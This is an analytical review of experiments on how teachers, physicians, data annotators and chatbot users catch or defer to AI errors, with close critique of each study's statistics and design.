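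Field data could also help. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners hired after August 2016, who never did the job without a score, would correct errors as well as those hired earlier. Within the earlier group, it would also be useful to compare responses to scores that were wrong because a query failed and scores that were wrong because the records were wrong. The screeners' experience would be the same in both cases, but in the second the file would contain the same error as the score.

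## Teachers: who is thought to have made the error

The Allegheny screeners always knew that a score came from an algorithm, so we can't tell from their decisions whether they would have treated the same score differently if a colleague had given it. Researchers can test this with a labelling experiment, in which everyone sees identical work but researchers randomly vary who they say produced it. Any systematic difference in responses must then come from the label.

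Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, ran such an experiment with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece.

### A mark of five out of ten

Each teacher reviewed one student exercise in their own subject, with a list showing which of its five answers were correct. The exercise already had a mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed to either a colleague or an AI grading system. Each exercise had either four correct answers, which made the fair mark 8 and the 5 too harsh, or only one, which made the fair mark 2 and the 5 too lenient. Teachers then gave their own mark. They could work out the fair mark by counting the correct answers, so neither difficulty nor missing information can explain why they left errors in place.

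The main measure was the "grading fairness gap":

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

Suppose the work deserves an 8 and a teacher raises the 5 to 6.5. Her gap is 1.5, while a teacher who leaves the 5 alone has a gap of 3. The measure ignores direction, so a teacher who gives 9.5 also has a gap of 1.5. The researchers got similar results when they took direction into account.

| Average gap | 5 attributed to a colleague | 5 attributed to an AI | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
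|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh error (fair mark 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient error (fair mark 2) | 1.94 | 1.82 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers stayed further from the fair mark if they thought an AI, rather than a colleague, had given it. Goulas and colleagues report that the gap was 22% larger, which is the adjusted difference of 0.302 divided by the average gap of 1.386 for marks attributed to a colleague. The adjustment accounts for teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties. Without it, the difference is 0.20, or 14%. Both figures are reasonable estimates because the AI and colleague labels were assigned at random, and the difference between them is smaller than the uncertainty in the 22% estimate, which has an interval of about 8% to 36%.

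The effect is about a third of a mark on a ten-point scale. If nearly all the teachers' marks were between 5 and 8, they removed about 54% of the harsh error when they thought it was a colleague's and 47% when they thought it was an AI's. Either way, they left roughly half of an obvious error in place, which is a bigger problem than the effect of the label. Some of them may have thought the work deserved less than 8. The experiment had no group that marked the work without seeing a suggested mark, so it can't show how much the 5 influenced them. The same researchers have registered a follow-up that includes such a group, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025).

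Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes teachers as less likely to correct the AI. The average gap doesn't establish that, because it could also grow if the same number of teachers changed the 5 but changed it by less.

For lenient errors, the label made no significant difference, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't matter, because the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh errors. When Goulas and colleagues analysed all the teachers together, they found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient errors. On average, teachers ended up further from the fair mark with the AI's lenient errors than with its harsh ones (1.82 compared with 1.59).

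The effect of the AI label on harsh errors was 0.46 of a mark among teachers under 51, 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, and 0.49 among those who rated themselves highly on technological literacy. Among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree and those less confident with technology, the effect was small and could have been due to chance. Megalokonomou told Monash Business School that the people promoting AI in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors, but this goes beyond the evidence, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even if its size barely differs between them. Goulas and colleagues also advise caution because some of the confidence intervals overlap.

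### Rated lower but followed further

After marking, teachers rated whoever had given the 5 on ability, intentions, fairness, responsibility and how understandable the reasons for the mark were. They rated the AI less favourably than the colleague, yet deferred to it more when it was harsh. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that distrust had not made the teachers more vigilant.

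Her explanation is that people take strictness as a sign of competence when it comes from an AI. The main support for this is a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the label's effect passes through some third variable, such as perceived ability. That part is a product of two estimates:

indirect effect = a × b

Here a is how much the AI label changes perceived ability, and b is how much the gap changes with each point of perceived ability among teachers who saw the same label. For harsh errors, Goulas and colleagues estimate an indirect effect of 0.218 through ability, or about 73% of the label's total effect, and 0.143 through responsibility, or 47%. The two shares add up to 120%, so the two explanations must overlap.

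Goulas and colleagues interpret the result as showing that the AI label raised perceived ability, and that higher perceived ability widened the gap. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in the harsh scenario, so *a*, the label's effect on perceived ability, is negative. The product can then be positive only if *b* is negative too, which would mean that teachers corrected the harsh mark more when they thought the grader was more able, rather than deferring to competence. For example, if the AI label lowered ability ratings by one point, each extra point of perceived ability would have to go with a gap 0.218 smaller. Unless the statistical adjustments reversed the difference in ratings, the proposed mechanism conflicts with the data.

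The ratings suggest another explanation. Teachers thought better of a lenient colleague than of a harsh one, but their opinion of the AI hardly depended on which kind of mark it gave. So the AI may not have benefited from being strict. Teachers may instead have thought less of a colleague who was unfair to a student, and corrected that colleague's mark more freely. This would produce the same difference between the labels. Separating the two explanations would require a third group who saw the 5 without being told where it came from.

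Even if the signs agreed, this mediation analysis couldn't establish the mechanism. The researchers randomised the label but not what teachers thought of the grader. They also asked for the ratings after the marking. This kept the questions from influencing the marks, but a teacher who had just left a 5 almost unchanged might have rated the grader as able in order to justify her decision. A third factor, such as how carefully she read the exercise, could also have affected both her mark and her ratings. Goulas and colleagues therefore call the analysis suggestive and propose testing the possible explanations by varying what teachers are told about the grader, such as its record of accuracy.

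### Aversion and appreciation

In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them err. But in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore reported that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. The teachers' response to harsh marks looks like appreciation, though their stated opinions sound more like aversion.

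Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, looked for both aversion and automation bias in the same people. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had up to ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

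| Easier images with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong recommendation | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to a right recommendation | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that rejecting right advice was much more common than accepting wrong advice in both groups, but the percentages in the second row can't show how often people rejected good advice that contradicted them. They seem to be percentages of all the easier images with AI advice, including those where the AI agreed with the person's first answer. The 702 members of the public each saw five easier images, about four in nine of them with AI advice. That makes about 1,560, which is close to the researchers' total of 1,592. Someone who identified an aircraft correctly, then kept her answer when the AI confirmed it, would therefore count as averse to algorithms.

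The difference between the groups in accepting wrong advice is more convincing. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at images with wrong advice, their statistical model predicted that cadets would switch to it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Cadets had been far more accurate in practice rounds (77% compared with 52%, barely better than guessing), so they needed advice less, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. They suggest military education and training with AI as a possible cause, but the cadets differed from the public in many other ways, and the public had taken the survey three years earlier, in 2022.

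Neither group switched significantly more often for the AI than for the human analyst. But the cadets switched nearly twice as often when they were told the source had been extensively tested as when they were told it was still being tested. This was useful information about whether to follow the source. The teachers in Goulas and colleagues' study had no such information, so they could only guess from the label how reliable the grader was.

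### A familiar test and an unfamiliar AI

People may also doubt an AI whose accuracy they know. In *AI adoption by human experts*, a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) surveyed 372 Danish primary care physicians. Each physician read six descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection, and estimated the probability of infection before and after seeing a test result. Some physicians saw a result from a dipstick, a strip that detects signs of infection in urine, and others saw one from a hypothetical AI.

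The physicians learned that either test would be positive in 80% of patients with an infection and negative in 60% of those without one. A positive result is therefore twice as likely with an infection as without (80% compared with 40%), while a negative result is a third as likely (20% compared with 60%). A negative result is stronger evidence, so it should change a physician's estimate more.

Physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result, and by 7.6 points (41%) less after an AI result. Much of the difference came from physicians who hardly used the AI. About 34% of physicians changed their estimates by less than three points for most patients when the result came from the AI, compared with 7% when it came from the dipstick.

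Huang and colleagues also estimated how much weight physicians gave each result, where 1 is the correct weight. For the dipstick, the weights were 1.07 for positive results and 1.12 for negative ones. For the AI, they were 0.87 and 0.55. The table applies these weights to a patient whose chance of infection was 50% before the test.

| Result | Correct probability afterwards | With the dipstick weights | With the AI weights |
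|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

With the AI, the estimate moved 15 points in either direction, as if positive and negative results were equally informative. Even physicians who used the AI gave too little weight to its negative results. This also affected treatment, since physicians who had intended to prescribe antibiotics were 38% less likely to change their minds after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

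Danish physicians know from their training that a negative dipstick of this kind is good evidence against infection. Huang and colleagues think the physicians applied this rule to the dipstick but had no such rule for the AI, and that giving them its accuracy figures did not make up for the lack of one. When asked for their reasons, physicians who used the AI tended to mention its accuracy or the extra data it drew on. Those who ignored it tended to express general distrust or say they couldn't tell how it worked.

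However, the groups differed in more than the label. The researchers told physicians that the AI used the patient's medical history and current dipstick result. Physicians had already seen part of that history, so they could reasonably have given the AI less weight. A second stage of the survey makes this explanation less likely. All the physicians saw both an AI result and a dipstick result, and the researchers told half of them that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. Those physicians should have changed their estimates by about 7 percentage points less than the others, but the two groups changed theirs by almost the same amount. Like the radiologists who counted the same evidence twice, they seem to have ignored the overlap even when the researchers pointed it out, so it would be surprising if they had allowed for overlap unprompted in the first stage.

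### What decides between deference and doubt

How much weight people give an AI depends partly on what they compare it with. The teachers gave a harsh AI mark more weight than a colleague's, while the physicians gave an AI result less weight than a test they had used for years. The same person could easily do both. People may also give an AI too little weight without having anything against AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to AI predictions, largely because they were overconfident in their own information.

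Researchers also name the behaviour differently depending on whether the advice is right. Ignoring every AI mark would count as good oversight in Goulas and colleagues' experiment, but as algorithm aversion in a school with an accurate grading system. Because the AI was never right, the experiment could reveal undercorrection but not overcorrection.

Seeing an AI err can make people averse to it, but that can't explain the physicians' doubts. They never found out which patients had an infection, so they never saw the AI make a mistake. Unfamiliarity better explains their doubts, and it might fade with use. The teachers saw only one mark each, and might have deferred less to an AI they had caught making several harsh errors.

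The direction of the advice mattered in both experiments. Teachers deferred more to an AI than to a colleague only when the mark was harsh, and physicians discounted the AI most when its result suggested that a patient had no infection. Professionals may believe bad news from an AI more readily than good news. This is speculative, because the teachers' result for lenient marks was very imprecise and Huang and colleagues reject a similar explanation for their physicians. If the physicians had been afraid of missing an infection, they should have changed their judgments less after a negative AI result than after a positive one, but they changed them equally.

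A school that wants to know how its teachers handle AI marks could give them a mixture of marks that are too high, too low and correct, and see which ones they change. It would learn little by asking whether they trust the system, since nothing in the Greek teachers' opinions suggested that they would defer to harsh AI marks.

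## Data annotators: task difficulty and the effort of correcting

The Greek teachers had to enter a mark for every exercise, so changing the AI's 5 took hardly more work than keeping it. In many jobs, accepting a machine's output takes one click, while correcting it means finding the right answer. Data annotators often work this way. They label documents and images or copy facts out of them, often to produce examples for training AI systems. To save time, an AI can first fill in each answer for the annotator to check, which is called pre-annotation. Errors that the annotators accept can end up in the next system's training data.

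In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave a task of this kind to 2,784 people in the United States, recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure attributed to an AI, such as 533 tonnes for a company's Scope 3 emissions in 2020. Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own operations, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other emissions along its value chain. Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves and modelled the wrong ones on errors that language models had made in earlier work.

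The experiment varied three things independently, which produced eight groups. Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected the AI's, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. Half saw three wrong figures in the first three tables, and the others saw three right ones. Half were told that the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75 on top of the £1.95 that everyone received. All participants then checked the same seven tables, four with wrong figures and three with right ones, in random order. Beck and colleagues measured performance only on these seven.

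### Errors that are hard to notice and errors that are hard to judge

| What was wrong with the AI's figure | How an annotator could tell | Share who rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt, for example with two digits confused | The number is not in the table | 82% |
| Taken from the wrong year or scope | The number is in the table, but in another row or column | about 77% |
| Not allowed by the task's rules | The number doesn't meet the definition | 31% |

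If a number is misspelt, an annotator can tell it is wrong because it isn't in the table. If the number comes from the wrong cell, it does appear in the table, so she also has to check the year and the scope. This extra check made a difference of only about five percentage points. Both kinds of error are hard mainly because annotators have to notice them. Once an annotator sees that the AI gave the 2019 figure for 2020, she needs no further judgment to know it is wrong.

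Errors that broke a rule were different, because an annotator could look at the right part of the table and still accept a figure that didn't qualify. The rules, which appeared at the bottom of every screen, required, among other things, that a figure cover the whole company and be an absolute amount.

Guessing would have caught half of these errors, so a rate of 31% means that something about the figures made the wrong answer look right. Participants made the opposite mistake with a table from BlackBerry, where only 21% accepted the AI's correct figure. To see that it was correct, they had to know that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions from either the average emissions of the local grid or their own electricity contracts.

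When most people misjudge a case, adding reviewers and taking the majority view makes the result less accurate. If three annotators checked each figure independently, each with the same chance of catching an error, a majority vote would catch 91% of misspelt numbers, up from 82% with one annotator, but only 23% of the figures that break a rule, down from 31%. Urging annotators to be more suspicious would help them catch the rule-breaking figures but lead even more of them to reject BlackBerry's. They lack knowledge of the rules, and Beck and colleagues concede that online workers are unlikely to have the knowledge the BlackBerry table required.

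The comparison between types of error has weaknesses. Each type appeared in only a few tables, so a confusing layout could account for part of a difference. Some participants may also have failed to notice the rule-breaking figures because they never read the rules. And nobody did the task without the AI's figures, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes people would have made on their own.

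Participants gave little sign of knowing which figures were troublesome. They spent almost the same time on tables with wrong figures (54 seconds) as on tables with correct ones (55 seconds). They also spent the same time whether their verdict was right or wrong. A manager therefore couldn't have used response times to identify which verdicts to recheck.

### More information and less certainty

To compare tasks, researchers need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on who is doing them. In *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023) adapted one from the organisational researcher Robert Wood and applied it to 127 articles on decisions made with AI. Component complexity is the number of distinct pieces of information a person has to process, coordinative complexity is the number of steps in the task, and dynamic complexity is how much either number changes during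 the task. They count the AI's prediction and any explanation of it as further pieces of information, so an explanation meant to help people check the AI also gives them more to process.

Only a few of the articles considered complexity when designing their tasks, and their results disagreed. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people did worse or found it harder to spot the AI's errors when they saw more features of each case. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no such effect, apparently because their participants learned the task as they went.

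Two later experiments varied complexity directly. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2024) defines complexity as the amount of information in a task and uncertainty as how unpredictable its outcome is. In the experiment, 258 people were asked to choose the best route for a trip using four, eight or twelve pieces of information, such as travel time and fares. Some planned a trip leaving now and saw exact values, while others planned one for two weeks later and saw ranges and probabilities. After choosing a route, participants saw the AI's suggestion and could change their choice.

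In *When in Doubt!*, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) gave a similar task to 256 people working in pairs. They defined complexity as the number of constraints to consider, either four or eight, and again created uncertainty by replacing exact values with ranges or probabilities. Each person first chose a route alone. The partners then discussed their choices, saw the AI's suggestion and agreed on a final route. In both experiments, everyone planned three trips, and the AI was right about two.

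| Right final choices | Individuals with AI | Pairs with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pieces of information | 79% | 79% |
| 8 pieces of information | 58% | 62% |
| 12 pieces of information | 61% | not tested |
| Exact values | 72% | 91% |
| Ranges or probabilities | 60% | 51% |

Someone who always followed the AI would have been right 67% of the time. People did better than that when they had four pieces of information or exact values, and worse otherwise. So having the same people check the same AI could be worthwhile for one kind of trip but not for another.

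The AI wasn't the main cause of the lower scores, at least among the pairs. Each member's own first choice was right 76% of the time with four constraints and 55% with eight, and 87% of the time with exact values and 45% with ranges. The final choices were a few points better in every case, though talking to a partner may explain some of the improvement.

Individuals switched from their first choice to the AI's more often as the task became more complex (18% with four pieces of information, 26% with eight and 34% with twelve). This helped when the AI was right. But when the AI was wrong and they had started with the right route, they kept to it less often. The researchers' measure of this fell from 0.64 with four pieces of information to 0.34 with eight and 0.38 with twelve. These figures are rough because each person received only one wrong suggestion. Still, people seem to have deferred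 more in general without getting better at telling when they should. Their trust in the AI, as measured by a questionnaire, didn't change significantly with complexity or uncertainty.

When the information was uncertain, individuals switched to the AI's answer more often, but pairs agreed with the AI less (43% of the time, compared with 65% with exact values). Salimzadeh and Gadiraju describe the pairs' result as increased disagreement with the AI's advice, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the pairs had become more sceptical. The AI was right two thirds of the time, so a pair that always found the best route would have agreed with it that often. Pairs who often chose a wrong route from the ten on offer would agree with it less, whatever they thought of it. Individuals also agreed with the AI less overall under uncertainty, despite switching to its answer more often, because their first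 choices had got worse.

Counting pieces of information doesn't capture everything that makes errors hard to catch. Beck's participants caught misspelt numbers far more often than numbers that broke a rule, though tables with either error can contain the same number of figures. Salimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge in their review that their measure omits information people need but don't have. It also deliberately leaves out ability, which matters a great deal when an overseer has to apply a definition.

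Wrong advice can do more damage on one task than on another that people find equally hard. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), non-experts judging art and professionals judging skin conditions both had a baseline accuracy of about 51% on cases where the AI's advice was misleading. The advice lowered accuracy to 34% for art and 44% for skin conditions. The professionals kept their correct judgements more often, but they also accepted correct advice less often. Both the people and the tasks differed, so expertise is only one possible explanation.

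### When objecting takes more work

Beck and colleagues expected people to reject fewer figures if each rejection meant extra typing. Survey researchers had seen similar behavior in respondents, who start answering "no" once they learn that a "yes" leads to more questions.

A simple calculation shows why effort should matter even to someone who wants to be right. Let q be the probability, in an annotator's view, that the AI's figure is wrong. Let B be what a right verdict is worth to her and e the extra effort of rejecting, measured in the same units. Rejecting is worth q × B − e to her, and accepting is worth (1 − q) × B, so she should reject only if

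q > ½ + e ÷ (2 × B)

If accepting and correcting a figure take the same effort, an annotator should reject any figure that is more likely wrong than right. But if a right decision is worth ten seconds of her time, and finding and typing the right value takes four seconds, she should reject a figure only if she is at least 70% sure it is wrong. In signal detection terms, the extra effort raises her response criterion, so she should catch fewer errors and also spoil fewer right answers.

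Participants who had to supply the right value made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones. In the raw comparison, their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), and the difference was statistically significant. Accuracy didn't differ in a regression that adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent.

Beck and colleagues' abstract gives a more negative impression. It reports that requiring corrections "reduced human engagement" and made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions, but it doesn't mention the fall in overcorrection. The claim about accepting wrong suggestions is right. But the evidence for lower engagement is that people made fewer corrections, and some of the corrections they didn't make would have been mistakes.

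Because four of the figures were wrong and three were right, accuracy stays the same if overcorrection falls by four points for every three points that undercorrection rises. To raise accuracy by two points, overcorrection has to fall by nearly five points even if undercorrection doesn't rise at all. BlackBerry's table may account for much of this. It seems to have been one of the three with right figures, and if so, it alone added about 26 points to the overcorrection rate, so a change in how people treated it could have moved the average considerably.

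The same requirement would have very different consequences where errors are rare. Suppose it raises undercorrection by three points and lowers overcorrection by four, which leaves accuracy unchanged in Beck's experiment. If only 5% of the AI's figures were wrong, the same changes would raise accuracy by about 3.7 points. The requirement would then do more harm than good only if missing an error were more than about 25 times as harmful as changing a correct answer to a wrong one. Missing a tumour could easily be that much worse, but missing one wrong figure among thousands in a dataset probably would not be.

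Laziness may not be the whole explanation either. A person who has to supply the right value must look for it, and if she finds nothing better than the AI's figure, she may realise that the AI was right. The search would then reduce overcorrection by giving her information, not by discouraging her from making corrections. This can't easily explain why people also accepted more wrong figures, so effort probably played some part. Researchers could separate the effects of effort and information by adding a third group who have to type out the figure even when they accept it. Accepting and rejecting would then take similar effort, but only people who rejected a figure would have to search for another.

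The experiment also can't show how well people repaired the errors they found, because Beck and colleagues counted a rejected wrong figure as a correction whatever value the participant then entered. And when a participant accepted a wrong figure, they can't tell whether the participant overlooked the error or saw it and clicked "correct" to save time.

As a remedy, they suggest having one group of annotators judge the figures and another correct the ones the first group rejects. The first group would then save no effort by accepting an error. But going by their own results, the first group would probably also reject more correct figures. This matters less if the second group is allowed to restore them.

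### Three early errors and a small bonus

Beck and colleagues found no clear evidence that people form an opinion of an AI from its first few answers and stick to it. Whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong made no clear difference to how participants handled the next seven. Participants had a chance to form an impression, since they spent longer on the first three tables (71 seconds each, compared with 48 later). By contrast, Beck and colleagues cite an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors.

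The researchers suggest that people either already had firm opinions of AI or judged each figure on its own. Another possibility is that many participants didn't know whether the figures they had seen were right. Beck and colleagues describe no feedback during the task, and without it, a person who accepts three wrong figures will think the AI has started well. The later tables would also have weakened any first impression, since more than half of the figures every participant saw in them were wrong.

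People respond to an AI's record when they can see it. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool's ten attempts to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants saw the result of each attempt and a summary at the end. They then stated the most they would pay for the tool to attempt new diagrams, knowing that each success would earn them $0.50. The computer picked a random price, and they bought the attempt at that price if their offer was at least that high, so they had no reason to misstate its value to them.

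The average offer was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, and had cared only about their average earnings, they would have offered about 45, 35 and 25 cents. Their offers fell as failures increased, but by much less than the tool's record seemed to justify. They may have doubted their own ability to instruct the tool, since they had to write the new instructions themselves.

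Anthis and colleagues also varied whether the tool failed on the simplest or the most complex diagrams. They expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, but the difference in offers (23 cents compared with 25) could easily be due to chance. However, their experiment measured willingness to use a tool, and people who are less willing to use an AI won't necessarily catch more of its errors.

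The bonus in Beck's experiment had no clear effect on accuracy or on corrections. It was a weak test of whether money helps, because a person with an average chance of reaching the top 10% could expect to gain only about 7 pence for checking ten tables. People also need to know what counts as a Scope 2 emission, and a bonus doesn't give them that knowledge. Experiments with chatbot users have tested payment together with feedback.

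### Attitudes to AI

A week before the task, some participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more of the AI's errors and were less accurate. More sceptical participants rejected more of the AI's figures, including more of the correct ones. The link between favourable attitudes and accepting errors remained after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences, time spent on the task and the experimental conditions.

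Only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants (44%) had answered these questions. The researchers had hoped to use only survey respondents, but too few came back for the task, so they recruited other people as well. These recruits performed much like the respondents with favourable attitudes, which Beck and colleagues take as a sign of what to expect from ordinary online annotators.

Attitudes were the strongest predictor of performance, according to the abstract, but they may not have caused the differences in it. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, as they did the bonus. Sceptical people may read more carefully or know more about company reports, and in that case making an annotator more sceptical wouldn't make her more accurate.

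The mix of figures also favoured sceptics. An annotator who rejected everything would have got 57% of the seven tables right, compared with 43% for one who accepted everything. Sceptics may therefore have done better partly because they were more ready to object and the AI made so many errors.

In the art judgement experiment in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, participants who did better when the AI misled them tended to do worse on the 19 cases where it was right, with a correlation of −0.42. If sceptical annotators behave like these participants, a company that hires only sceptics to check a good system could end up with less accurate data.

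Beck and colleagues advise measuring relevant attitudes where possible and choosing annotators who differ in them, rather than hiring only sceptics. They also worry that AI researchers, who tend to think well of AI, may overlook errors when they evaluate systems. Their experiment didn't test this, and AI researchers may also know more about how such systems fail.

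## Chatbot users: payment, feedback and warnings

The annotators saw an AI's figure in every table, while people who use a chatbot decide for themselves when to ask. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied what chatbot users do with the answers. They ran three experiments with seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind easily and a right one that takes some thought. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

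Participants could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) inside the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short justification each time. The researchers randomised which questions it got wrong, and about half of its answers were wrong. Participants typed in their own answers and could use the chatbot as much or as little as they liked.

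The first experiment had 359 participants, 238 of whom could use the chatbot. Those 238 consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Participants without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with it answered 71.0% correctly when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including questions on which they didn't consult it.

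The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, so many of those who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. A better measure is the loss of accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, which was 14 percentage points across all questions. If that loss came entirely from the 53% of questions on which people consulted it, they lost about 27 points on those questions. By this rough calculation, the chatbot caused about a third of the wrong answers that matched its own.

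Although the chatbot was wrong half the time, people who had it got about 51% of the questions right overall, five percentage points more than people without it.

In the second experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. The time limit made people less accurate with or without the chatbot, but they followed its wrong answers about as often as participants with no limit did (72.3% compared with 74.6%).

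### Payment and feedback together

In the third experiment, 450 people answered the questions online. One group earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The other group received neither the bonus nor the feedback. Everyone also answered one question, placed at random, without the chatbot.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
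|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answers, when they consulted it | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Rejected its right answers, when they consulted it | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Answered correctly without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The correction rate doubled while overcorrection fell. Participants mainly got better at telling wrong answers from right ones. Their signal detection sensitivity, d′, rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, while their response criterion, c, fell only from about 1.0 to 0.8.

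They still accepted 58% of the wrong answers. The last row shows that they also got much better at answering the questions alone, which may be why they recognised more of the chatbot's mistakes. Compared with working alone, wrong answers from the chatbot lowered their accuracy by about 19 percentage points with the bonus and feedback and 12 without. That difference could be due to chance, because each person answered only one question alone, but there is no sign that wrong advice had become less harmful.

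Shaw and Nave always gave the bonus and the feedback together, so their experiment can't show which of them helped.

### Film details that the model got wrong

Payment alone had a smaller effect in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). Its five experiments had 3,132 participants and used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about, so that a language model would have little to learn from. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, answered almost every question incorrectly. Participants could always decline to answer.

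In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments added a payment for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

| Experiment | Payment | "I don't know": without AI, with AI | Right answers: without AI, with AI |
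|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, payment rule stated once | No | 17%, 1% | 28%, 10% |
| | Yes | 21%, 2% | 33%, 17% |
| Advice on request, rule repeated at each question | No | 32%, 2% | 28%, 11% |
| | Yes | 41%, 8% | 27%, 16% |
| Advice shown automatically, rule repeated | No | 35%, 1% | 27%, 7% |
| | Yes | 39%, 7% | 27%, 14% |

Across the unpaid groups in these three experiments, accuracy fell from 27.5% without the AI to 9.2% with it. If people had used the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge, they would have given more wrong answers but no fewer right ones, so some must have given up right answers that they knew or would have guessed. Many of these were probably guesses, since the researchers marked generously. For the question about which vehicle a character drives, for example, they accepted "a car" but not the AI's answer, a Fiat 500.

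The unpaid participants gained nothing by declining to answer, because they lost nothing for a wrong answer. The paid participants had a reason to decline whenever they thought an answer was more likely wrong than right. With the rule repeated at each question, the average person would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without the AI and about 36 cents with it.

The payment made people ask the AI less often. They asked it 4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in one experiment, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in another. The payment also raised the accuracy of people who had the AI by five to seven points. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere, so some of the gain may have come from a search engine.

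Together, the two papers suggest that money helps most when people can reach the answer through effort. Thinking longer may help someone solve the bat-and-ball problem, but nobody can work out the colour of a uniform they don't remember. When people worked without AI, the bonus and feedback raised accuracy on the reasoning questions by 22 points, while payment raised accuracy on the film questions by about five points in one experiment and not at all in the other two. The annotators' bonus had no clear effect, which also fits this pattern.

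### What the film questions can and cannot show

Following an AI is usually sensible when the AI is usually right, so when people follow good advice, researchers can't tell whether those people evaluated it or deferred to it. Marcoccia and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions on which the advice was nearly always wrong. Following it could not improve the answers, so people who said "I don't know" less often were not making efficient use of a reliable tool.

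But the participants didn't know that, so they had to judge the AI by their experience with other chatbots, which may have been good. They deferred when deferring was harmful, but the design doesn't show that they were unreasonable to expect good advice.

It also doesn't show how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three got the vehicle question wrong but often got the others right. Someone who copied their answers would probably have scored far above the 27.5% that people scored alone. Like the experiment with the Greek teachers, these experiments could reveal undercorrection but not overcorrection.

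Capraro told IBM Think that participants seemed to be "outsourcing the judgment altogether", whereas people usually move only partway towards a human adviser's opinion. But none of the experiments included a human adviser. The finding about human advisers also comes largely from tasks in which people can average two estimates, which is impossible with answers such as Fiat and Toyota.

### Confidence

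Both papers found that people with an AI were more confident, although it gave them many wrong answers.

| | Average confidence (0 to 100) | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning questions, no chatbot | 65.3 | 45.8% |
| Reasoning questions, with chatbot | 77.0 | about 51% |
| Film questions, no AI | 29.6 | 28% |
| Film questions, with AI | 75.9 | 10% |

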